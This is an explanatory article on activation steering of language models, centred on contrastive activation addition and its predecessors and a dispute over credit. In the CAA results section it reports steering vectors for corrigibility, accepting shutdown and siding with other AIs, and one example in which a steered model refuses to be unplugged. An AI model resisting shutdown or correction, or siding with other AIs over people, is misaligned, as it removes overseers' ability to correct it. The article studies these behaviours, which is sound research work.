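In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner and Hubinger, turned the approach into a general method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), and tested it on seven behaviours. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a computational linguistics conference.

The method works as follows:

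1. Collect questions with two possible answers, (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour. A question about corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct or change you, asks the model to give up its core goal for a new one. One answer accepts and the other objects.
2. Make two copies of each question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the opposite letter.
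3. Run the model on both copies, record the residual stream at the answer letter in one layer, and subtract the second recording from the first.
4. Average the differences over all the questions.
5. While the model answers a new prompt, multiply the average by a coefficient and add it in that layer at every position after the user's prompt, including the words the model has just written.

For N questions, the vector for layer L is:

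v = (1/N) Σ [activation at the matching letter − activation at the opposite letter]

Almost every step differs from ActAdd:

| | ActAdd | CAA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One pair of words or sentences, found by trial and error | 290 to 1,000 questions, each with both answers |
| Where to subtract | At every position, after padding the shorter prompt | Only at the answer letter |
| Result | A row of vectors, one per position | One vector |
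| Where to add | At the first few positions of the prompt | At every position after the prompt |

The two copies of a question are identical up to the answer letter, so neither needs padding and no word lines up with an unrelated one. The vector is added after the prompt, so it directly changes the positions from which the model predicts new words. When Turner's group added a wedding vector at the end of a GPT-2-XL prompt, this broke the text, but an average over many questions should contain no single word for the model to continue.

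Averaging should also remove whatever is peculiar to one question. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, that the first reflected sycophancy and that the second reflected accidents of wording. Three questions might give the differences (2, 3), (3, −2) and (1, −1). Their average is:

((2 + 3 + 1)/3, (3 − 2 − 1)/3) = (2, 0)

The average lies exactly on the sycophancy axis, while the first question alone would have given a vector 56 degrees away from it. If the residual stream at some position is (4, 5), adding the average gives (6, 5) and subtracting it gives (2, 5). Adding the first difference instead gives (6, 8), which changes the second number more than the first. Real differences never cancel this neatly, but if their accidental parts are independent, averaging over n questions divides the typical size of those parts by the square root of n. With 1,000 questions, about a thirtieth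 remains.

Averaging can't remove anything that the matching answers have in common, and the most obvious candidate is the answer letter. In Rimsky and colleagues' plots, the activations always formed separate clusters for A and B, but they separated by behaviour only in later layers. If the matching answer is (A) in a fraction p of the questions, the average contains 2p − 1 times the difference between the two letters. The letters therefore cancel when p is 0.5, but a fifth of the difference remains when p is 0.6. *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets*, another post by Rimsky from August 2023, recommended assigning the letters at random for this reason.

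Random letters don't help if the answers themselves share a second property. Accepting a new goal is corrigible, but it also means agreeing to a request. The corrigibility questions could therefore produce a vector for general agreeableness, which would make the model give more "corrigible" answers on similar questions. In *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, his January 2024 forum post announcing the results, Turner made the related point that calling something a corrigibility vector doesn't guarantee that it produces the kind of corrigibility the researchers intended.

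According to the researchers, a single answer letter can hold information about a behaviour because a model that has just processed its own supposed answer prepares to generate a justification for it. They checked this by letting Llama 2 continue the text after each letter. In one question, a Sikh user asks which of two statements about Sikh teachings the model agrees with. After the letter for the answer that agreed with the user, the model generated "As a Sikh, I completely agree" and praise for the scripture. After the other letter, it generated text saying that many paths can lead to fulfilment.

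### Effects on seven behaviours

Some of the questions came from Anthropic's collection of evaluations written by language models. The group had language models write others, including those on refusal and hallucination (making up facts). For each behaviour, it set aside 50 questions for testing and did not use them to compute the vector.

To choose the layer, the researchers steered at each layer with the same coefficient and looked for the largest effect. The middle of the network worked best, and they settled on layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter chat model and layer 14 in the 13-billion one. Rimsky's first vectors had come from much later layers. The researchers suggest that abstract behaviour is easiest to change in the middle because early layers are still close to the input words and late layers are already close to the output words. They acknowledge that vectors naturally differ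 in size between layers, so another coefficient might have favoured another layer. They chose the layers using the same test questions they reported results on, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

The 7-billion-parameter chat model gave these results at layer 13. Each cell shows the value with the vector subtracted, without steering, and with the vector added, always with a coefficient of 1. The multiple-choice figure is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other is an average score from 0 to 10 that GPT-4 gave to free-form answers:

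| Behaviour | Questions behind the vector | Multiple choice | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs over people | 360 | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 950 | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
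| Accepting shutdown | 903 | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

The paper labels the fifth behaviour "Survival Instinct", but a high score means the model accepts being switched off. In one example, the model invited the user to unplug it when this behaviour's vector was added, and refused when the vector was subtracted.

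Most of the multiple-choice effects are large. Adding the corrigibility vector raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.64 to 0.91, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.20. The project had started with the sycophancy vector, which came from the same kind of question, but only subtracting it had the intended effect. Both adding and subtracting it made sycophantic answers slightly less likely.

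Free-form answers are the more important test, since people seldom ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. The researchers wrote new questions by hand for sycophancy, and for the other behaviours they removed the answer options from the test questions. The vectors usually still worked, even though the prompts no longer resembled a multiple-choice test. The short-term reward vector was much more effective on these open-ended questions than on the multiple-choice ones. However, the transfer is mainly between formats, because the questions cover the same subjects as before. One commenter on Rimsky's work found this kind of generalisation uninteresting and would rather have seen tests in which a weak supervisor makes mistakes in the training examples.

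The refusal vector did not change the free-form scores, but the test may have missed a real effect. The researchers fine-tuned one model to refuse and another to comply. The first chose the refusing answer to every multiple-choice test question and the second never chose it, yet their free-form scores were only one point apart, at 5.34 and 4.34. Either the prompts gave the model little reason to refuse, or GPT-4 was poor at judging whether it had refused.

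The researchers also note that GPT-4's scores as a judge can depend on how they word its instructions, and that its biases may differ from a person's. They scored a sample of the answers themselves and found that their scores agreed well with GPT-4's. In the first version of the paper, GPT-3.5 sorted answers to questions with false premises, and many of the answers it labeled as hallucinations contained stage directions such as "\*adjusts glasses\*". The researchers suspected that the model that wrote those answers had been joking.

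These averages also hide how much the effect varies between inputs, which later studies measured. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) gives one reason to expect this variation. CAA adds the same vector regardless of how much of the behaviour the activations already contain, so with the same coefficient the model can refuse strongly on one prompt and weakly on another.

### What steering cost in accuracy

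The researchers used MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, to check whether steering damaged the model. They gave the 13-billion-parameter chat model two options per question and measured the average probability it assigned to the correct one. This average was 0.63 without steering and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 when they added or subtracted one of the seven vectors.

Rimsky and colleagues call this a minimal reduction. But guessing between two options would score about 0.5, so the unsteered model was only 0.13 above chance. Subtracting the hallucination vector cut this margin nearly in half, to 0.07, and subtracting the sycophancy vector cut it to 0.08. These are the two largest losses, and both come from subtracting a vector, as a developer would do to reduce these behaviors. Most of the other changes were small, and adding several of the vectors raised the score slightly.

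On TruthfulQA, again with two options, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the score to 0.57. In the smaller model, the changes were +0.01 and −0.05. These changes are in the same direction as those in Rimsky's first post, but they are far smaller than one would expect from her examples, and they vary by subject. Subtracting the vector raised the score on misinformation questions from 0.73 to 0.84 but lowered the score on religion questions from 0.72 to 0.66. The researchers describe the effect as small and in need of more study.

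Reducing sycophancy also doesn't always make a model more accurate, because users are often right. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares CAA with vectors for doubtful or scrutinizing personas, which other researchers had made for role-playing. It reports that, in the two models it covers, these vectors also reduced sycophancy but preserved accuracy when the user was correct, while CAA did not preserve it. A vector made by contrasting agreement with disagreement may simply make a model disagree more.

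### Adding the vector to a prompted or fine-tuned model

The first version of the paper compared CAA with few-shot prompting, which puts examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter model, sycophantic examples had almost no effect, while the vector changed the answers by a similar amount whichever examples were used. Commenters on Turner's forum post noticed that in the larger model, examples meant to discourage sycophancy had increased it. One of the researchers agreed that the comparison was weak. The team had not chosen the examples to work well, and every prompt had also included a fixed instruction to be "helpful, honest and concise".

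The later version gives each behaviour its own pair of system prompts, which are instructions that the model receives before the conversation. For sycophancy, one prompt describes the model as an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good, and the other describes it as thinking for itself and always being truthful. Rimsky and colleagues report that CAA has an effect on top of such prompts, although they acknowledge that better prompts might have achieved more. They also changed the abstract, from saying that CAA "outperforms" fine-tuning and few-shot prompting in the first version to saying that it is effective "over and on top of" fine-tuning and system prompts in the published one.

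Turner had predicted that steering would also add to the effect of fine-tuning. He argued that a model has little left to learn from fine-tuning on two-choice questions once it gives the desired letter a probability near 1. CAA compares the model's activations after each letter, and these can still differ when the model is nearly certain of its answer. A commenter suspected that fine-tuning might work as well as CAA if it gave more weight to answers the model had considered unlikely, but nobody reported trying this.

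To test the prediction, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat model on the same questions, once for and once against each behaviour. They then steered the fine-tuned models further in the same direction. GPT-4 scored the free-form answers from 0 to 10:

| Behaviour | Trained for it | Trained for it, vector added | Trained against it | Trained against it, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
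| Siding with other AIs | 3.66 | 3.42 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Corrigibility | 6.49 | 7.28 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| Hallucination | 5.12 | 5.80 | 3.96 | 3.02 |
| Short-term rewards | 3.50 | 6.16 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Accepting shutdown | 8.86 | 8.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Refusal | 5.34 | 4.42 | 4.34 | 4.36 |

The vector helped in seven of the fourteen cases, most of all for short-term rewards. In some of the others, the score was already 0.00 and couldn't fall further. When commenters pointed out that the first version showed no added benefit for reducing sycophancy, Turner similarly replied that both methods had already brought it close to zero, so the test couldn't show whether there was one. The prediction holds for corrigibility, hallucination and short-term rewards, but not in general.

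Fine-tuning alone also moved the scores further than steering alone for several behaviours. The model fine-tuned to be corrigible scored 6.49, compared with 4.70 for the model that was steered but not fine-tuned. The comparison is meaningless for increasing sycophancy because the fine-tuning failed. The resulting model picked the sycophantic answer in only 44% of test questions, less often than it would have by guessing. The researchers had not tuned the training settings.

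### Other layers, the base model and single words

Rimsky and colleagues found that vectors made at layer 13 also worked when added at other layers of the same model, and had an even stronger effect at some earlier layers. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17, which they suggest is because the model has already used the relevant information by then. They conclude that the direction represents the behaviour in general rather than something specific to layer 13. This is plausible, since all layers share the same residual stream.

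The researchers also made vectors from the base model and added them to the chat model, where they had a considerable effect, especially between layers 10 and 15. Vectors from the two models generally became less alike in later layers, apart from a peak in similarity between layers 7 and 15. Meta's chat training therefore seems to have changed the representation of these behaviours less in the middle of the network, where steering also works best.

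Finally, the group compared the vectors with the activations at each word of ordinary answers, using the cosine of the angle between them. In an answer that declined to help someone break into a friend's Instagram account, the activations at "I cannot help" pointed along the refusal vector, and those at the words describing the break-in pointed against it. In an answer about cake, the activations at "just a small one now" pointed along the short-term reward vector, and those at the words about having more cake later pointed against it. None of these texts contained an answer letter, so the vectors must represent more than the letters A and B. But the examples don't show whether the vectors represent a behaviour or the words that usually accompany it. For instance, "just a small one now" matched the short-term reward vector even though the model wrote it while explaining why it would rather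 wait for the larger cake.

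## Which other methods steered networks this way, before or at the same time?

ActAdd and CAA both represent a property as a difference between activations, then add that difference to a network's activations as it runs. Researchers had been doing similar arithmetic on representations of words since 2013 and of face images since 2015. By 2022 they had steered a small GPT-2 model by adding vectors to its activations. They found those vectors by optimisation, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a vector to make a desired output more likely. Several groups published related methods in 2023, the year of the GPT-2-XL post.

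### Arithmetic on words

Neural language models learn a vector for every word in their vocabulary. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took such vectors from a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text one word at a time, and used them to solve analogies. To find the word that relates to "king" as "woman" relates to "man", they computed

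king − man + woman

and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. The result was very close to "queen". Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, one for rank and one for gender, with "king" at (5, 2), "man" at (1, 2) and "woman" at (1, −2). The sum is (5, −2), which has a king's rank and a woman's gender.

They tested the method on 8,000 questions about grammar, such as which word relates to "law" as "years" relates to "year". Their largest vectors gave the right word for 39.6% of the questions, while guessing would succeed far less than 1% of the time.

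*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) built on this result with the faster models that became known as word2vec. One of them, Skip-gram, learns word vectors by predicting the words around each word. It gave exactly the right word for 55% of analogies about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. However, the search for an answer excluded the words in the question. If the difference between "woman" and "man" is small compared with the vector for "king", then adding it to "king" may give a vector whose nearest word is still "king". The scores therefore show that the difference points in a useful direction, even though the right word may not always be the nearest one to the sum.

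Word arithmetic doesn't steer a network, because nobody feeds the result back into a running one. A word's vector is also part of the model's weights and is the same in every sentence, while ActAdd uses activations the model computes from a whole prompt. The difference matters, since the word embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" were not enough to make GPT-2-XL noticeably angrier.

### Arithmetic on faces

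Image researchers applied the same idea inside networks that generate pictures. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, trained an encoder, which compresses a picture of a face into a list of numbers called a latent vector, together with a decoder that turns a latent vector back into a picture. They used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face images with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person wears glasses. The network did not see the labels in training. Afterwards the researchers used them to compute a vector for each attribute:

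attribute vector = mean latent vector of images with the attribute − mean latent vector of images without it

They added this vector to a face's latent vector and decoded the result. The new picture showed the same face with glasses, for example, or with a fringe that matched the original hair in colour and texture. They judged the results by looking at examples, and warned that the method would have difficulty with attributes that often occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick.

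White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, ran into this problem with a "smile vector", which he used in an online service that added smiles to pictures or removed them. Removing a smile also made the face look more male. Women smile more often than men in CelebA:

| | Male | Not male |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% |

Men therefore make up 35% of the smiling faces but 48% of the others. If the effects of smiling and gender add up, the smile vector contains −0.13 times the vector from female to male faces, so subtracting it moves a face towards the male average. White duplicated images until the groups were balanced and recomputed the vector, which removed the gender change. He separated smiling from having an open mouth the same way, although 75% of the smiling faces in the collection have open mouths.

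Balancing works only if the dataset has a label for the unwanted property. White made a blur vector and subtracted it to sharpen pictures, but this also brightened them. He suspected that the people who labelled the images had been more likely to call dark ones blurry, and CelebA has no brightness label to use for balancing. So he blurred copies of a set of images with software and took the difference between the mean latent vectors of the blurred and original sets. Since both sets contain the same faces, everything except the blur should cancel. Turner's group made the cheese vector in much the same way. CAA is closer to White's first attempt, since its vectors can also pick up an unlabelled property.

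Steering GPT-2-XL differs from using attribute vectors to edit faces in two ways. A decoder is trained to draw faces from latent vectors, including random ones, but GPT-2-XL was not trained to handle a vector added halfway through the network. Attribute vectors are also averaged over many images, as CAA vectors are over many questions, while most ActAdd vectors come from a single pair of prompts.

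### Searching for the right change

Early work on steering language models through their activations relied on gradients. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model towards a topic or sentiment. Their method, PPLM, needs an attribute model, which estimates how well the text fits the goal. For a topic, the attribute model can be a list of words, with the estimate being the total probability that GPT-2 gives to those words as the next token. For sentiment, they trained a single-layer classifier.

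PPLM changes the keys and values that the model stores for earlier positions in the text. Attention uses the keys to decide which positions matter for the current one, and then brings in their values. For every new token, the program does the following:

1. Run GPT-2 on the text so far and let the attribute model score the prediction.
2. Use a backward pass to calculate how the stored keys and values should change to raise the score, and change them slightly in that direction.
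3. Repeat this three to ten times, then choose the next token from the new prediction.

In symbols, if H is the stored history and ΔH the change to it, each step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the attribute, α is the step size and γ controls how strongly the step depends on the gradient's length. Left alone, this would soon push the model into producing nonsense that scores well. The program therefore also penalises the KL divergence between the changed and unchanged predictions, and blends the two when it picks a token.

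Human raters judged whether the resulting passages had the intended topic or sentiment. The researchers also tried generating several passages and keeping the one that the attribute model scored highest:

| | On topic | Right sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2, one passage | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| Unchanged GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 41.5% |
| Changed keys and values, one passage | 46.9% | 39.6% |
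| Changed keys and values, best of several | 51.7% | 73.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement in topic relevance came from changing the activations. The model also used more words that were related to the topic but not on the list. For sentiment, changing the activations did no better than picking the best of several ordinary passages, and it lowered the raters' fluency score from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Combining the two methods worked much better than either alone and raised fluency to 3.29.

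PPLM calculates a new change to the network's activations for every token, rather than using a fixed steering vector. This lets it adapt to the text but requires several backward passes per token. ActAdd needs only forward passes, and a user can save its vector and reuse it with any prompt.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, came closer to ActAdd by adding a fixed vector to GPT-2's activations. They used the version with 117 million parameters, which has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. They wanted to know whether one vector could make the model write a particular sentence. Starting from random numbers, they adjusted the vector z by gradient descent to maximise the log-probability of the target sentence:

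z = argmax Σ ln p(token t | earlier tokens, z)

The model's weights stayed the same. To test a vector, the researchers gave the model only a start marker and the vector, and let it choose the most probable token at each step. They measured the match with BLEU, which counts shared sequences of up to four words and reaches 100 for an exact copy:

| Where they added the vector | At every position | At the first position only |
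|---|---|---|
| After attention in layer 6 | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| After the MLP in layer 7 | 100.0 | 99.25 |
| Word embeddings | 33.99 | not listed |
| Just before the final prediction | 6.72 | not listed |

The middle of the network worked best here, as it later did for CAA. But a vector that reproduces a sentence may not represent its meaning. The researchers estimate that the vector's 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes and a 128-word text only 896, so the vector has enough room to encode the words one by one. They tested this by trying to recover sentences with shuffled words and sequences of random tokens. Both were harder to recover than ordinary sentences from books, and random tokens were the hardest, so the vectors rely at least partly on what the model has learned about language.

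They also tried a version that resembles prompting, placing optimised vectors in front of the word embeddings. With one vector, the score was 81.7, and it levelled off below 99 even with 50, so one vector in the middle of the network did better than many at its input.

Their work on sentiment resembles ActAdd most. Subramani and colleagues optimised a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews from Yelp, a website where customers rate businesses, and subtracted the two averages. To rewrite another review, they optimised a vector for it and added the difference:

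new vector = vector for the review + λ × (mean positive vector − mean negative vector)

With λ = 1, the model wrote "the desserts were very bland", but with λ = 1.5 it wrote "the desserts were very tasty". In the opposite direction, "the taste is excellent!" became a repetitive sentence about bitter taste at λ = 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at λ = 2. The method did about as well as some autoencoders designed to change a text's style, though systems based on machine translation did much better on a different test set.

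The final subtraction is the same as in ActAdd, but the vectors are produced differently. ActAdd records the model's activations when it is given "Love" and "Hate", whereas the Yelp experiment runs 200 separate optimisations to make a sentiment vector, plus another for every review it rewrites. The goals also differ, since the Yelp experiment edits a given sentence and ActAdd changes how a model continues a prompt.

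In December 2022, Ilharco and colleagues applied subtraction to weights instead in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted its old weights from its new ones. The difference is a "task vector", which they could add to a model to give it the skill or subtract to weaken it:

new weights = original weights + λ × (weights after fine-tuning − weights before)

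If fine-tuning raises a weight from 2 to 2.3, for example, subtracting the task vector gives 1.7. Unlike ActAdd, the method requires fine-tuning.

### Vectors for facts and tasks

In 2023, several groups worked on changes more specific than a shift in mood or subject. Hernandez and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, by adding a vector to the residual stream at a single token position. Like Subramani's group, they found their vectors by optimisation. According to Turner's group, these edits were specific and reliable, unlike the group's own Eiffel Tower vector.

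Merullo and colleagues steered a language model without optimisation. They found that when the model names a country's capital, the country appears in the residual stream first. In one example, applying the unembedding matrix partway through the network gives "Poland", and the MLP in layer 19 then adds a vector that changes this to "Warsaw". Copying that vector into an unrelated context changed "China" to "Beijing". The vector works like the difference between a capital and its country in word arithmetic, except that the model computes and uses it during a forward pass. It is the output of a single MLP, while ActAdd uses the difference between everything that has accumulated in the residual stream for two prompts.

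Todd and colleagues used the term "function vector" for a vector that makes a model carry out a task. A language model can often work out a task from examples in its prompt, such as a list of countries with their capitals. In the simplest version of the method, the researchers average the model's activations over many such prompts, then add the average to its activations as it reads a prompt with no examples, such as "England:". If the vector works, the model answers "London". Their main method combines the outputs of selected attention heads, which run in parallel within each attention layer.

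Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, published in December, improved the simple average. A language model's activations are not spread evenly around zero but share a large constant offset. The researchers describe the activation for example i as

xᵢ = αᵢ f + b + vᵢ

where f is the direction of the desired behaviour, αᵢ its strength in this example, b the offset and vᵢ whatever is peculiar to the example. Averaging over many examples removes most of the last term, but b remains. They estimate b by averaging activations over a sample of general training text, then subtract it:

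steering vector = mean activation on the target texts − mean activation on general text

Suppose the offset is (10, 0), fantasy stories add (0, 1) and sports stories add (0, −1). The two averages are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are only 11 degrees apart. Subtracting the offset leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Something similar happened in GPT-2-XL. At layer 29, the uncentred vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all best matched the words "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centring, the fantasy vector matched "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

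Jorgensen and colleagues added their vectors only at the last token position of a single layer. They tested function vectors in GPT-J on six tasks, including naming capitals and translating English words into French. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly because of gains on those two tasks. Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the offset did not seem to predict where it would help.

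They also compared their method with ActAdd's "Love" minus "Hate" in GPT-2 Small, by having the model continue toxic comments. Both methods reduced toxicity, but a centred vector made from a set of loving texts reduced it more and gave the most positive continuations. The comparison isn't quite fair to ActAdd, which used one pair of words instead of a dataset. The main advantage of centring is that it needs no opposite, so it can also steer towards things without an obvious counterpart, such as fantasy stories. In an example with Llama 2, a fantasy vector turned a story about a boy playing football into one in which he finds a magical fairy in the garden.

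The offset may also explain why a second prompt could help in ActAdd. Both prompts' activations contain it, so subtracting one from the other removes it, as Jorgensen and colleagues suggest. The TransformerLens library would not already have removed it, although the commenter who tested "Love" alone assumed it had. The library makes the entries of each vector average to zero, but this leaves in place any pattern of high and low entries that all the vectors share. The offset doesn't explain, however, why that commenter found no benefit from the second prompt.

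### Linear probes and representation engineering

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, for example to tell true statements from false ones. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + constant

A positive score means "true" and a negative one means "false". The weights form a vector of the same length as the activations, so researchers can add it to them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, did this with a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. He changed which moves the model predicted by adding or subtracting directions that probes had learned for the contents of each square.

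*Inference-Time Intervention*, also from 2023, describes a method for making language models more truthful. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head to find the heads whose outputs best separate true answers from false ones, then shifted those outputs in the truthful direction as the model generated text. Their method needs labelled answers and changes selected heads, whereas ActAdd needs two prompts and changes the whole residual stream at one layer.

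Later that year, Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, which combines reading a concept from a model's activations and controlling it in one approach. For reading, they introduced linear artificial tomography (LAT). They gave the model contrasting inputs, such as instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, recorded the activations and looked for the main direction in which they differed. They could then measure how strongly new activations pointed in this direction, or add the direction to them. They used the approach to build a lie detector and to reduce power-seeking behavior in models. Some of the vectors had side effects, as White's smile vector did. For instance, a model steered to be happier refused fewer harmful requests.

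The blogger Scott Alexander described these results enthusiastically in "The road to honest AI". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in "On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering" that Zou and colleagues had not shown that their method adds much beyond ordinary linear probes. As far as he could tell, a standard classifier read the concept just as well in the one experiment that included it. He was unsure what that experiment compared, because Zou and colleagues used the name LAT for all the methods in it. He also didn't think a single experiment could settle the question.

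LAT can work without labels, though Greenblatt thought this made little difference in practice compared with probes. Someone still has to build a dataset in which the intended concept varies more than anything else. Otherwise, LAT finds whatever varies most.

Greenblatt saw a real difference in controlling the model. In the same experiment, the standard classifier's direction apparently steered poorly, possibly because a classifier needs only enough information to tell the classes apart. Suppose that dishonesty raises two activations by 2 each, but the second also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. The classifier will rely almost entirely on the first, so adding its vector hardly changes the second, even if later layers use it. For control, though, Greenblatt thought the right comparison was with fine-tuning, and he didn't believe that Zou and colleagues had made that comparison.

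He also doubted that reading and control involve the same thing. A detector may respond to lies already in the text. Adding the detector's direction may make the model process the text as if it contained lies and continue in the same style. Neither is the same as the model being about to lie.

His criticism is about what the experiments showed, and it doesn't establish that LAT is no better than a probe. He found the framework useful and thought the method might need less data than others. He also suggested that simply taking the difference between the average activations of two classes could serve both purposes, though he didn't know whether anyone had shown this. White had shown it for images in 2016, when he used his smile vector to detect smiles as well as to add and remove them. He detected smiles by multiplying the vector with the latent vectors of faces, and classified 87% of faces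 correctly in one model and 68% in another.

### Where ActAdd and CAA fit

ActAdd and CAA belong with the methods that compute a vector directly from activations, without training or optimisation for each new vector. The methods below are in rough order of publication:

| Method | Source of the vector | Training or optimisation for each vector? | Where researchers add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word arithmetic | Difference between two word vectors | No | To another word's vector, outside the running network |
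| Attribute vectors for faces | Difference between two averages of latent vectors | No | To the latent vector, before the decoder |
| PPLM | Gradients from an attribute model | Yes, at every token | To the keys and values of earlier positions |
| Sentence vectors in GPT-2 | Search for a vector that produces the sentence | Yes, for every sentence | In a middle layer, at the first position or all |
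| Task arithmetic | Difference in weights before and after fine-tuning | Yes, fine-tuning | To the weights |
| Fact editing in GPT-J | Search for a vector that changes the fact | Yes | To the residual stream at one position |
| **ActAdd** | Difference between activations on two prompts | No | To the residual stream at one layer, usually at the first positions |
| Capital-city vector | Output of one MLP | No | To the residual stream in another context |
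| Inference-time intervention | Activations on true and false answers | Yes, probes to choose the heads | To the outputs of selected attention heads |
| Representation engineering | Main direction of difference between contrasting inputs | Only a statistical analysis of the activations | To the activations |
| Function vectors, simple version | Average over prompts with examples of a task | No | At the last position of the prompt |
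| **CAA** | Average difference over many questions with opposite answers | No | To the residual stream at one layer, at every position after the prompt |
| Mean-centring | Average over target texts minus average over general text | No | To the residual stream at one layer, at the last position |

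## Was activation addition new, and who disputed the credit?

Turner's group wrote in its GPT-2-XL post of May 2023 that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to the residual stream, but that it was the first to do so without using machine optimisation to find the vectors. The group kept this claim in the paper that followed in August. The paper's original title ended in "Without Optimization", and in the abstract the group contrasted its method with past work that had learned its steering vectors.

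The post also described activation addition as "a brand new way to interact with language models". Two machine learning researchers objected in the comments that the idea was well known outside the forum. A year later Turner complained that others were not giving his group enough credit.

### Earlier and simultaneous work

Most of the earlier work on language models is consistent with the narrow claim. Subramani's group added vectors to GPT-2 in 2022 and Hernandez's group added them to GPT-J in 2023, but both found their vectors by optimisation. Nanda steered his Othello model with directions from trained probes. The post also discusses soft prompts, which are optimised vectors placed in front of a prompt's word embeddings, and prefix tuning, which optimises activations at the first few positions. Prefix tuning changes the model in nearly the same place as ActAdd but needs training. *Representation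 Engineering* came out in October 2023, after the post and the preprint.

Merullo's group came closer to ActAdd, since it took its capital-city vector straight from a forward pass. Turner's group called this parallel work. A commenter also pointed to a similar 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues on the vectors that a transformer's MLP layers add to the residual stream. Graduate students read the thirty words most associated with each vector and noted the concepts they saw. Geva and colleagues then strengthened some of these vectors by hand to make GPT-2 less toxic. This was arguably steering without optimisation, a year before ActAdd. But the vectors were already in the model's weights, so a user could only choose among them, whereas ActAdd makes a new vector from any two prompts.

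Image researchers had gone further. White's smile vector needed no optimisation, and the post calls the method Larsen and colleagues used in 2015 "very similar to ours". It also cites *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, a 2016 paper that added glasses or a smile to a face, or changed its age, by shifting the features of ordinary image networks. Nobody had trained these networks for editing, or GPT-2-XL to accept added vectors. In 2017 Gabriel Goh extracted directions from the internal representations of image and language models. One direction controlled whether a generated sentence described one aeroplane or a group. Turner wasn't sure from the account whether Goh had added new vectors or changed the strength of existing ones.

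Steering a network by vector arithmetic was therefore not new in 2023. But none of these earlier works subtracted a transformer's activations on one short prompt from those on another, then added the result while the model processed a third. Turner's group seems to have been the first to publish this method for a language model.

### The argument in the comments

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, called the post the "most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen" and said it lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point. When another reader asked how he ranked it against other work, such as RLHF, Kwa replied that alignment needed more ways to make AI systems behave as people choose, and that no other work had shown as much promise for fine control over a system's internals. On 25 May he amended his comment to say that he now found RLHF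 more impressive for what it could get systems to do, but still thought editing activations had opened up more promising directions.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who posts as Dan H and later co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, asked for a more thorough discussion of related work. He had looked for a mention of *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, the December 2022 paper that adds and subtracts differences between weights, and finally found one sentence about it in a footnote. His side of the exchange is in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*.

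Oliver Habryka, a moderator of the forum LessWrong, objected. He counted about ten related works, the number Hendrycks had named as standard, and saw nothing wrong with putting some in footnotes. Hendrycks explained that a related-work section should let a busy reader judge quickly how new a result is. He suspected that many readers were seeing this kind of arithmetic for the first time and would overestimate the post's novelty.

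Daniel Filan, another reader, then noticed that Hendrycks had mistaken a visual break in the section for its end. Hendrycks had seen only two works, while Turner later counted fourteen. Hendrycks admitted the mistake but kept his main objection. The works after the break were much older, and the recent paper he cared about was still in a footnote. He asked what Kwa's praise implied about the alignment community's ability to notice progress made elsewhere, if that paper's authors had come up with a similar idea months earlier without belonging to the community.

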